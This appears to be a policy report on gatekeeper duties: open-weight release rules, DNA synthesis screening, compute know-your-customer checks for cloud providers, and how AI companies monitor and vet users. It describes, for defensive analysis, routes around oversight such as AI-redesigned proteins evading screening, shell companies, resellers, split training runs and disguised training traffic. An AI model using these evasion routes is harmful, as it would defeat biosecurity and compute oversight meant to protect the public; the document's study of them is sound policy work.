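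### Duties at the point of release

The strongest reason to regulate the release of open-weight models is that it cannot be undone. Requiring tests before release would affect only the few companies that can build the most capable open models, and they already spend heavily on training them. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, open or closed, to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

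Opponents stress the benefits of open models. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, researchers can study its internal workings, and a small firm can build a product without depending on a competitor's prices. A strict duty could end these benefits if developers decided it was safer not to release anything. Mandatory tests would also be harder for a university laboratory to afford than for Google, although legislators could exempt weaker models.

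Another objection is that a test should measure the additional harm a model makes possible, because blocking a release achieves little if people can already get the same help from a search engine or an older open model. This is a fair point about any single release, but if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can pass the test while the total danger keeps growing.

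The value of a release duty also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) estimates from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

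These gaps give governments a short warning. If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability in January, an open one may have it by the summer or even by April. A regulator could use that time to decide what to test for, and companies could use it to repair vulnerable software, but it is very little time to pass a law.

A national rule could easily fail. If the United States had stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, Americans could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger by these estimates. A release duty would therefore need to cover the leading developers in both countries to keep a dangerous ability out of open models. Without an agreement between the two countries, governments could still require checks on customers who rent the computing power needed to run the largest models, but not on people who own suitable machines.

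## DNA synthesis companies: screening orders and customers

A DNA synthesis company makes DNA to order. A customer enters a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for DNA's four building blocks, on a website, and the DNA arrives by post. Laboratories use it to develop vaccines, drugs and crops. But anyone can look up the sequences of many dangerous viruses, and in 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of American screening with that experiment.

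A DNA synthesis company makes the DNA needed to turn a design into a biological agent. It is a much better gatekeeper than a telephone company because it sees exactly what the customer wants before making it and can withhold the DNA by refusing the order. It can also stop a design that came from an AI model whose safeguards failed. But the company cannot tell from a sequence what the customer intends, since a scientist who studies a dangerous virus and a person who hopes to release it may want the same DNA.

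### How a company screens an order

Suppose a university scientist orders part of a gene from a dangerous bacterium, hoping to develop a vaccine.

1. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing, but this one does.

2. The company checks the customer. Basic checks cover the scientist's institution, email address and delivery address. After a match, the company may also ask for a licence or call the university's biosafety officer.

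3. An expert reviews the match, considering whether the DNA could really contribute to harm and whether the scientist's stated purpose makes sense.

4. The company ships the DNA, refuses the order or reports it to the authorities, and keeps a record.

American rules issued in 2024 defined a sequence of concern as one that most closely matched a federally regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had the same sequence. The exception matters because dangerous bacteria share many genes for ordinary tasks, such as copying DNA, with harmless relatives. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), companies could also exempt sequences that posed no known risk, and did not have to verify the legitimacy of customers who ordered them.

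### Voluntary screening and two tests of it

Companies began screening voluntarily in the 2000s. They had reason to worry about their reputations. In 2006, a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Leading companies agreed on common checks through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, partly to stop customers from shopping around for a seller that did not screen. The US health department published voluntary guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023.

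A test linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that these checks were weak in practice. A fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered DNA fragments related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 companies. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that 36 of the companies shipped them. Consortium members did so about as often (12 of 13, or 92%) as the other companies (24 of 25, or 96%).

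Both the screening software and the customer checks failed. A company that had asked to speak to the laboratory's safety officer would have discovered that neither the officer nor the laboratory existed. The test does not show that an ordinary customer could have made the virus, which also takes skill and equipment. But tests like this one are the best evidence available, because attacks with synthetic DNA are so rare, if any have happened, that nobody can measure whether screening reduces them.

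A 2025 study in *Science* found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening programs missed some of them, and the programs' developers responded with patches. A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), tested four patched programs on a harder version of the problem. Two detected the redesigned proteins robustly without further changes and performed better than the American rules of the time required. The other two improved after upgrades.

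These results are encouraging about the software, but Horvitz still called for new methods because AI design tools will keep improving. The results also provide little information about the companies that use the software. A good detector doesn't help if a seller hasn't installed the latest version or ships an order after a careless check of the customer.

### The American rule for buyers

In April 2024 the White House science office moved from voluntary guidance to a condition on federal funding. Under its framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from companies that followed the screening rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Some institutions went further, including Texas A&M University, whose *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment*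 (2025) applied the restriction to all its life sciences research, whoever paid for it.

The framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, with stricter screening to follow in October 2026. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement, a national policy known as NSTM-6, appeared 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, and will take full effect in October 2027.

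The new policy keeps the same basic method but adds outside verification. Under the 2024 framework, companies mostly attested to their own compliance. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, will now set standards for screening systems and test those systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. To qualify for the list, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the sequence), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

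Penalties fall on the buyers. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, a researcher who violates the policy can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole university. A university therefore has a strong reason to control what its laboratories buy, which makes it something like one of Van Loo's enforcer-firms.

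A would-be attacker is unlikely to have a grant, which is the weakness of a rule for grant holders. The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy will stop attackers mainly if suppliers find it easier to screen everyone than to run a separate system for grant holders. NTI notes that suppliers may do this but do not have to, and that a company with only private customers has little reason to screen at all.

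Funding is another problem. The policy requires NIST to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences and test the screening systems, but only as far as available funds allow. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work in so little time. FinCEN has a similar funding problem with banks' reports.

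### Rules that bind sellers

Other laws and proposals differ in whether they act on sellers or buyers:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, NSTM-6 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Takes full effect in October 2027 |
| California law of 2022 | Buyers at the state's public universities | In force |
| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Sellers | Before Congress |
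| European Biotech Act | Sellers and makers of synthesis machines | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Sellers and makers of synthesis machines | Stalled |
| UK screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it only advises sellers and buyers | Published |

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules for sellers. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a summary of the bill, puts the maximum civil penalty at $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and NTI is already asking the next Congress to combine them.

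The European proposal would cover every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the European Union. Mehta and Hopkins report that national authorities would audit companies according to risk, and that fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $400 million, the maximum fine would be $20 million, far more than the American bill's maximum. Sellers would also have to report suspicious transactions, much as banks do.

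New Zealand's bill stalled over a dispute about its separate provisions on genetically modified organisms. The British guidance recommends most of the same checks as the American policy, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. China has no national screening policy, although BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two large Chinese suppliers, belong to the industry consortium and have declared that they screen orders.

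### The cost of screening when rivals do not

A company that screens orders and customers voluntarily is at a disadvantage to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies each sell a gene for $100 and make a profit of $10. If one spends $4 per order on screening software and expert review, it must give up 40% of its profit or raise its price. Its customers may also have to answer questions and wait longer. Some will switch to the other company, and those with something to hide have the most reason to switch.

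If screening prevents an epidemic, everyone benefits, including rival companies that spent nothing on screening. Zakaria and colleagues describe this as a free-rider problem. It also meets Kraakman's condition that private incentives be inadequate.

Zakaria and colleagues cite an industry survey that found public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers. The share of DNA that companies screen is probably much higher, because the largest suppliers generally screen and some smaller ones may do so without saying so publicly. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers said that the companies they bought from did little or no screening, mostly because few of those countries had clear rules.

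Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have endorsed bills that would require screening. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that requiring every company to screen would protect those that already do, because rivals that refused would lose access to the world's largest market. The requirement could also give large companies an unfair advantage. If compliance staff cost a fixed $200,000 a year, they would add 20 cents to each order at a company with a million orders a year, but $20 at a company with 10,000. Outside screening services could reduce this difference by spreading the cost over many suppliers.

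An American duty on sellers could have effects abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to those customers, and might then screen their other customers too. Mehta and Hopkins think the rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate assumes foreign suppliers don't run a separate, unscreened service for everyone else. An American regulator would find such a service hard to detect.

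*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for lawful customers to buy, and published information to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are careless. This last aim is in tension with a public list of approved suppliers, which universities need in order to follow the policy but which also shows which companies are not on it.

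### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A laboratory that owns one can make a sequence without placing an order that a company could refuse. As with a 3D printer, any check after the sale has to be built into the machine.

The 2024 framework dealt with the sale of DNA synthesis machines. The newer policy, NSTM-6, requires the machines to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, and NIST must approve the conditions for any limited offline use. The European proposal would also require machines to include screening.

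A built-in control would work better for DNA than for gun parts, though not as well as it does for banknotes. NIST will maintain a common list of sequences of concern, which gives DNA the advantage over gun parts, but scientists often have good reasons to make part of a virus. A synthesiser that refused every sequence matching the list would stop vaccine research, so someone still has to review the scientist's reasons.

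The policy also covers only new machines. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many synthesisers that laboratories already own. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't require it. Gronvall adds that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, so even perfect control of sellers and machines would leave other ways to make dangerous DNA. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

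### Screening an order without reading it

Screening can expose valuable secrets. A drug company's orders may reveal a product years before the company announces it, and an outside screening service would see the orders of many competing companies. The list of dangerous sequences used for screening is also sensitive, because a detailed list could help an attacker. Cryptography can keep both the order and the list private while they are compared.

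In one standard method, software turns a stretch of the order into a number, *x*. The DNA company chooses a secret number, *r*, and sends the screening service *x* to the power *r*. The service raises what it receives to the power of its own secret key, *k*, and sends back the result. The company then undoes its own step, which leaves *x* to the power *k*. The service has already raised the number for every sequence on its list to the power *k*, so the company can look for a match among these scrambled numbers.

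Suppose *x* is 4, *r* is 5 and *k* is 3. The company sends 4⁵, or 1,024. The service cubes it and returns 1,073,741,824. The company takes the fifth root and gets 64, which is 4³. If a dangerous sequence also has the number 4, it appears on the scrambled list as 64, and the company finds the match. With numbers this small, the service could easily guess the order. Real systems use a different kind of arithmetic, so the service can't learn anything about the order from the number it receives, and nobody can feasibly work out the key.

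SecureDNA, a Swiss organisation that employs one of Zakaria's co-authors, offers encrypted screening of this general kind. According to PolicyRisk, the Cotton–Klobuchar bill would also require sellers to support some privacy-preserving checks.

Encryption can keep the sequence private in the great majority of orders, which match nothing, but after a match an expert has to see the sequence and learn about the customer to decide whether to ship the order. NSTM-6 also requires verified screening services to report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so a service that cannot read orders would need the seller to reveal the flagged ones. Encrypting the sequence does not hide the customer's identity, which the seller must record and keep for eight years.

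## Cloud providers: identifying customers who rent computing power for AI

Cloud providers rent out computers in their data centres, which customers use over the internet. The largest providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, also rent out the specialised chips that companies need to train AI models. Like a DNA synthesis company, a cloud provider can turn customers away before they make anything. But unlike a DNA synthesis company, which reads each order, it normally can't see what customers are building, because it promises to keep their code and data private.

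Some researchers, and Microsoft, which is a provider itself, want the law to make cloud providers check the customers who rent the most computing power, or "compute". The American government proposed a broader rule in 2024, but it seems never to have taken effect, so nobody can measure the results of such a duty yet. The case for the duty depends on what a provider could learn and how easily customers could get around the checks.

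### Where rented compute gives control, and where it does not

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that the compute used in training had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, and cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. Few developers can afford to build data centres on that scale, so many rent them. Far fewer companies can rent out that many chips than can offer bank accounts, so a government that wanted to know who was building powerful models would need to ask only a handful of companies.

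Renting also lets the provider see how much compute a customer is using and switch it off at any time, whereas a chip maker can't recall chips or control how they're used once it has sold them abroad.

This control does not extend to companies that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, because they would have to report themselves. Heim and colleagues see a similar problem in close partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, because both partners gain from fast progress and could be tempted to file false reports together. They suggest a whistleblower scheme and more outside scrutiny for such cases.

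Customer checks also miss small models. Egan and Heim accept that some specialised models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons without needing much compute, but would leave those to other safeguards. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model to write phishing messages may need only one good computer. And an American duty does not bind a foreign provider that has its own chips.

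### Checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim proposed that the United States require customer checks only above a set amount of total compute, initially about as much as developers had used to train the leading models of the time. A business renting a few chips would notice no change. For a customer approaching the threshold, the provider would do roughly the following:

1. Identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, using the same 25% ownership test as the banks, and check the answers against government registries.

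2. Ask what the compute is for, and whether the customer will rent any of it to others.

3. Compare the customer with high-risk profiles written by the government, and report any match. Warning signs might include a place on a sanctions list, unexplained funding, or a request for much more compute than today's best models need.

4. Watch for changes, such as a customer who said it would run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.

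5. Keep records, and pause or end the service if the government orders it.

The first step should be fairly easy. An order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, which already wants to know whether the customer can pay. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. For the borderline cases, they suggest automatic warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

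They want regulators to show early that they will impose serious penalties for deliberate violations, because banks' compliance with reporting rules stayed low until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

Heim and colleagues later described four roles for providers: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. Securing means protecting customers' models from theft, with guards, firewalls and barriers between one customer's work and another's. Ordinary measures like these should stop opportunistic thieves but probably not state-backed hackers. Unlike most duties on intermediaries, this role protects the customer as well as the public.

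Record keeping means storing basic information about who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model after an incident. Verifying means checking that customers are who they claim to be and that their use of the chips matches what they declared. Enforcing means slowing, refusing or ending the service. For example, the provider could refuse to start a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

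Heim and colleagues would keep verification separate from enforcement. The police may have reasons unknown to the provider for stopping a customer, and some violations call for a fine or a warning instead of a shutdown.

### Calculating compute from a bill

A provider charges customers by the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours of use. It can use those figures to estimate the largest training run a customer could have carried out, without looking at any code or data.

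Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which allows for the time it spends waiting for data. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

A 2023 presidential order on AI set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A customer renting 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach it. To reach it in a month, the customer would need about 100,000 chips.

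The answer depends heavily on the assumed speed. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed in this example, it would take about 32,000. A provider can get a better estimate by measuring how heavily the customer uses the chips, for instance from built-in counters or electricity use.

Even an accurate total of a customer's computing use gives only an upper limit on the size of any one model. The customer might have trained one large model or twenty small ones, or left half the chips idle. Egan and Heim note that developers typically use two to four times as much compute as the final training run needs, because they experiment first. A threshold based on a customer's total use would therefore catch some developers whose finished models fall below it.

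### Recognising a training run

Hardware data can help show what a customer is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a nearly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. A finished chatbot, by contrast, constantly receives questions from outside and sends back answers. Providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often already collect such data to keep their machines running well.

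Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Researchers trained programs on records of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the programs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. This is promising, but Heim and colleagues warn that conditions in real data centres are more varied than those in most such studies. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator.

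The threshold makes such errors easier to handle. If a provider has fifty customers with enough chips for a leading model, a 5% error rate means it misjudges two or three of them, and it can phone those customers before it reports anyone. A large bank with millions of customers can't do that for every alert.

A customer could try to disguise training by using its chips inefficiently or changing its traffic with outside networks, but this would waste compute. If a disguise added 30% to the cost of a $100 million training run, the extra $30 million might deter a start-up that wanted to avoid paperwork, though perhaps not a government-backed laboratory.

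### What confidential computing might add

None of these measurements show what a model is learning. A company training a model to design medicines and one training a model to design toxins could rent the same chips for the same time and produce similar patterns of traffic. The 2023 order had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a provider could not check whether a model fit that description without reading the customer's data. The provider also could not tell whether a model had passed a safety test or what the customer intended to do with it.

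Confidential computing might provide some of this information. It uses a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, that hides code and data even from the company that owns the machine. The chip can also produce a signed statement about what ran inside. A developer could use such a statement to prove to a regulator that its model got a particular score on a particular test, without handing over the model. Nvidia's H100 already has the necessary hardware, as do some processors from Intel and AMD.

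When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. Proving which data went into a model was especially difficult, and one proposed method required the developer to show sensitive data to the person checking it.

Confidential computing can also make oversight harder, since some providers sell it because it prevents them from looking at a customer's work. It would help a regulator only if the law required developers to produce the signed statements. Even then, a statement that a model had passed a weak test would be of little use.

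### American rules since 2021

The American rules began as a measure against hackers, who can rent American servers under false names and use them for attacks. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers.

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added duties aimed at powerful models. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the clusters' locations. At that speed, a cluster could reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. The order also told the department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models.

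In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. As Heim and colleagues describe it, the rule had three main parts:

- **Identification.** American providers would verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little compute they rented, and of those customers' beneficial owners. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to do the same.

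- **Reporting.** Providers would tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that met set technical conditions.

- **Cutting off.** The government could make providers limit or end service to particular foreign customers, or to a whole country, but only where there was a pattern of malicious cyber activity.

The department's rule was quite different from Egan and Heim's proposal, which called for thorough checks on a few very large customers and could have covered Americans too. The rule would have applied to a student in Brazil renting one small server but not to an American company training the most powerful model in the world. It also would not have let the government stop a training run on the grounds that the finished model might be dangerous. A federal telecommunications advisory committee had already criticised the plan to identify every foreign customer, arguing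 that it would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American competitiveness.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting training runs but left the 2021 order in place. The identification rule appears to have stalled too, since Microsoft was still asking the government to impose such a duty in December 2026.

Export controls have a related gap. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Egan and Heim found that Chinese companies could still use the same chips through the cloud. A House bill of July 2023 would have banned this. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because it would push Chinese customers to suppliers the United States would have no control over. They preferred monitoring large customers and refusing those on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign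 organisations subject to export restrictions.

In May 2025 the department warned providers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This test is weak because a provider that asks no questions is unlikely to know. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote access to chips much as it controls exports. But in December lawmakers were still examining whether Chinese companies could get compute from American clouds, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

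### Microsoft's proposal of December 2026

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to pass an AI safety law in the first half of 2027. The plan included customer checks, which Microsoft had supported since 2023. Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) now called for them at several points in the supply chain. Providers would identify anyone who obtained "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk AI capabilities, find out who ultimately controlled that access, and watch for signs of evasion or serious misuse. According to The News International, providers would also have to report suspicious behaviour.

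KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* reports that the checks would be modelled on anti-money-laundering rules and also cover intermediaries. Microsoft says it already runs checks in proportion to risk on Foundry, its service for building AI applications.

It is unclear how many customers the plan would affect. The white paper refers to frontier-scale compute and high-risk capabilities, which would limit the checks to relatively few customers. But according to *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026), the published list of steps calls for cloud providers to know the customers "who are accessing AI models". Taken literally, that could include every small business that uses a chatbot through a cloud account.

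Microsoft wants the government to test the most advanced models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that the company would exempt open-weight models to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. KBY Technologies describes a narrower exemption, covering only open-weight models below the frontier. Smith argued that customer checks could give open-weight models an extra layer of protection.

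Requiring cloud providers to identify customers who rent computing power for AI makes some sense, because anyone who runs a large open-weight model for many users needs a lot of chips, and the company that rents out those chips can ask questions that the model's developer cannot. The checks would not reach people who use their own machines or a foreign provider, and they would miss most small-scale misuse. Someone who adapts an open model for fraud might rent eight chips for a weekend, and a threshold low enough to catch that customer would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses and university laboratories.

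Critics questioned Microsoft's motives. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire*, wrote that the push for rules looked more like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft also makes money when customers run open-weight models on its cloud, whoever developed them. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* had made that point about an earlier letter in which Microsoft defended open models. Such a business would benefit from rules that require tests of closed models but only customer checks for open ones.

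A commercial motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, and customer checks would put duties on Microsoft too. The proposal may not become law. KBY Technologies cites press reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto even a bipartisan bill.

### Shell companies, resellers and split training runs

A customer who wants to avoid the checks could hide behind a newly formed company. Egan and Heim hoped that the Corporate Transparency Act would make this harder, but FinCEN has since exempted American companies from reporting their owners. A cloud provider, like a bank, would therefore depend largely on what the customer told it. But a company with no history seeking $50 million of compute should attract more attention than one opening an ordinary bank account. Few customers are that large, so a provider or a government team could investigate each of them.

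Resellers are another way around the checks. If a provider rents 20,000 chips to a reseller, which rents them on to twenty customers, the provider may know only the reseller's name. The 2024 rule and Microsoft's plan both address this by extending the checks to resellers. The provider can also see whether the chips exchange data with one another. If chips that supposedly serve twenty separate customers do so constantly, they are probably working on a single job.

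A developer could also split its training among several providers and stay below the threshold at each, much as some bank customers split cash deposits to stay under $10,000. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult for the most advanced models. A new generation has typically needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the new model needs 10²⁷, the developer would have to use more than ten providers, and few providers have enough suitable chips.

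The argument is weaker for a model only slightly above the threshold. A developer that needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations could do half the training with one provider, copy the unfinished model and complete it with another. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to look at the rate of use as well as the total. A customer who rents 100,000 chips for a week would complete only about a quarter of 10²⁶ operations, but very few customers rent that many chips for any length of time.

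Providers could detect more splitting if they compared customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest using cryptography that reveals only the names two lists have in common, similar to the method for screening DNA orders privately. Competition law might be an obstacle, because rivals who share information about customers can also use it to fix prices. The American competition authorities have said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to be a problem, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for compute.

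Technical progress may be a more lasting difficulty. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. The government could lower the threshold, but each reduction would bring in more customers and weaken the scheme's main advantage, which is that it affects very few of them.

### Foreign customers and smaller competitors

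Foreign customers might leave American providers to avoid the checks, and some already have reasons to distrust those providers. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the American government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. A European company might not want the same government to learn when the company is training a new model and how large the model is.

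If those customers moved to providers in countries without such rules, American companies would lose business and the American government could no longer track the training runs. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government. They also propose an international body like FATF, which sets standards against money laundering. Microsoft likewise wants countries to agree on minimum checks, so that customers can't seek out the country with the weakest ones.

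The United States could also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that did not require checks. The threat is strong while the United States and its allies lead in making the chips, but it would give other countries another reason to develop their own. Some governments might still keep their rules loose to attract data centres, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low taxes.

For smaller providers, the burden depends mostly on the threshold. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would cost about $14 million for the month. A few days of checking would add very little, and a provider too small to offer such a cluster would have nothing to do. If the duty applied to everyone who uses an AI model through the cloud, a small provider would need identity checks and compliance staff for customers who might spend $50 a month.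 Microsoft, which could spread those costs over far more customers, has proposed that large providers share their checking tools with smaller ones. That would reduce the difference but make the smaller companies depend on a competitor.

The largest providers also compete with some of the customers they would check. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop AI models, and they already know from billing records how much compute a rival rents from them. Under a customer-check law, they could also ask what the rival plans to do with it. Lawmakers could require providers to keep the answers from their own AI teams, or have large customers explain their plans directly to the government.

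## Companies that sell access to AI models: monitoring and vetting users

A company that runs its own AI model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, receives every request and produces every answer, so it sees much more than a cloud provider that only rents out computers. It can refuse a request, store the conversation or close the account, and it keeps this control as long as the model stays on servers that it or its partners run.

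Such a company should therefore be an excellent gatekeeper. Its main difficulty is working out what its users intend. A DNA synthesis company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, but nobody can write such a list for ordinary language. Someone who asks for a polite email telling customers that their card has been blocked may work for a bank or may be planning to impersonate one.

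### From a request to a suspension

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses the company's Claude models. The current version, in force since 12 November 2026, prohibits phishing, malware, weapons development, covert political campaigns and much else. Suppose a phisher opens an account and asks Claude for help with fake messages from a bank. Anthropic can act at several points:

1. Automated classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise harmful content, check requests and answers as they pass and can block them.

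2. Other software searches stored conversations for suspicious patterns across sessions and accounts.

3. A reviewer may look at what the software has flagged and decide whether it is a real violation.

4. The company can warn the user, slow or limit the account, suspend it, or close it.

A novelist or a teacher of computer security could easily trigger a block without breaking the rules. The policy also forbids banned users from returning under a new account, though Anthropic can enforce this only if it recognises them.

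Anthropic's new policy lets it restrict an account when it suspects a violation, whereas under the 2025 version it had to learn of one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). That makes sense for fraud, where proof often arrives after the money has gone, but a business that has built its product on Claude could lose access over a mistake. The new version also adds warnings and limits, which Anthropic can use as milder measures while it investigates.

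Misuse is rare, so false alarms can outnumber real violations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about one in 50,000 (0.002%) contained requests that broke the company's election rules. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged one lawful conversation in 1,000 would raise about 50 false alarms for every real violation.

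A company can tune a classifier to miss less misuse or to interrupt fewer people, but usually not both. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it started with a very broad biology classifier and planned to narrow it later, rather than hold the model back until the classifier was more precise. Much of the burden fell on biologists with harmless questions.

### One model with two levels of access

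Vetting users is one way to avoid this problem. In June, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model.

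Anthropic's current restricted model is Claude Mythos 5.2, which vetted organisations can get through the company's verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. The cybersecurity programme also covers some of the company's less capable models, and since October it has had three levels of access instead of one. Anthropic offers the cybersecurity programme only on paid plans, and customers don't need it for everyday secure programming.

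In 2025 Anthropic was vetting some users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information. The last check matters because anyone who steals a vetted customer's password also gets that customer's wider access. Since February 2026 OpenAI has run a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives users who verify their identity fewer restrictions on security work.

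These programmes assess the person making a request rather than the request itself. A request to find a flaw in a piece of software can read the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker, so a classifier cannot tell them apart from the text alone, but a check on the customer sometimes can. DNA companies use the same method when they telephone a university's biosafety officer to check a customer.

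However, vetting favours established organisations. A hospital's security team can easily show that it is legitimate, but a talented teenager who reports software flaws may have only past work to show. The company also sets the criteria. If a few companies sell the best defensive tools, their private decisions will determine who can use those tools to defend a network. Laidlaw raised the same public-law worry about gatekeepers and speech.

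### Why the companies want to store conversations

A careful wrongdoer will split a fraud into separate requests. The wording may come from one account, the web page from a second and the payment form from a third, and each request may look innocent. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that software cannot catch such schemes if it checks each exchange and immediately deletes it. Stored data also helps to reveal when someone has stolen a customer's login details, because the account's behaviour changes.

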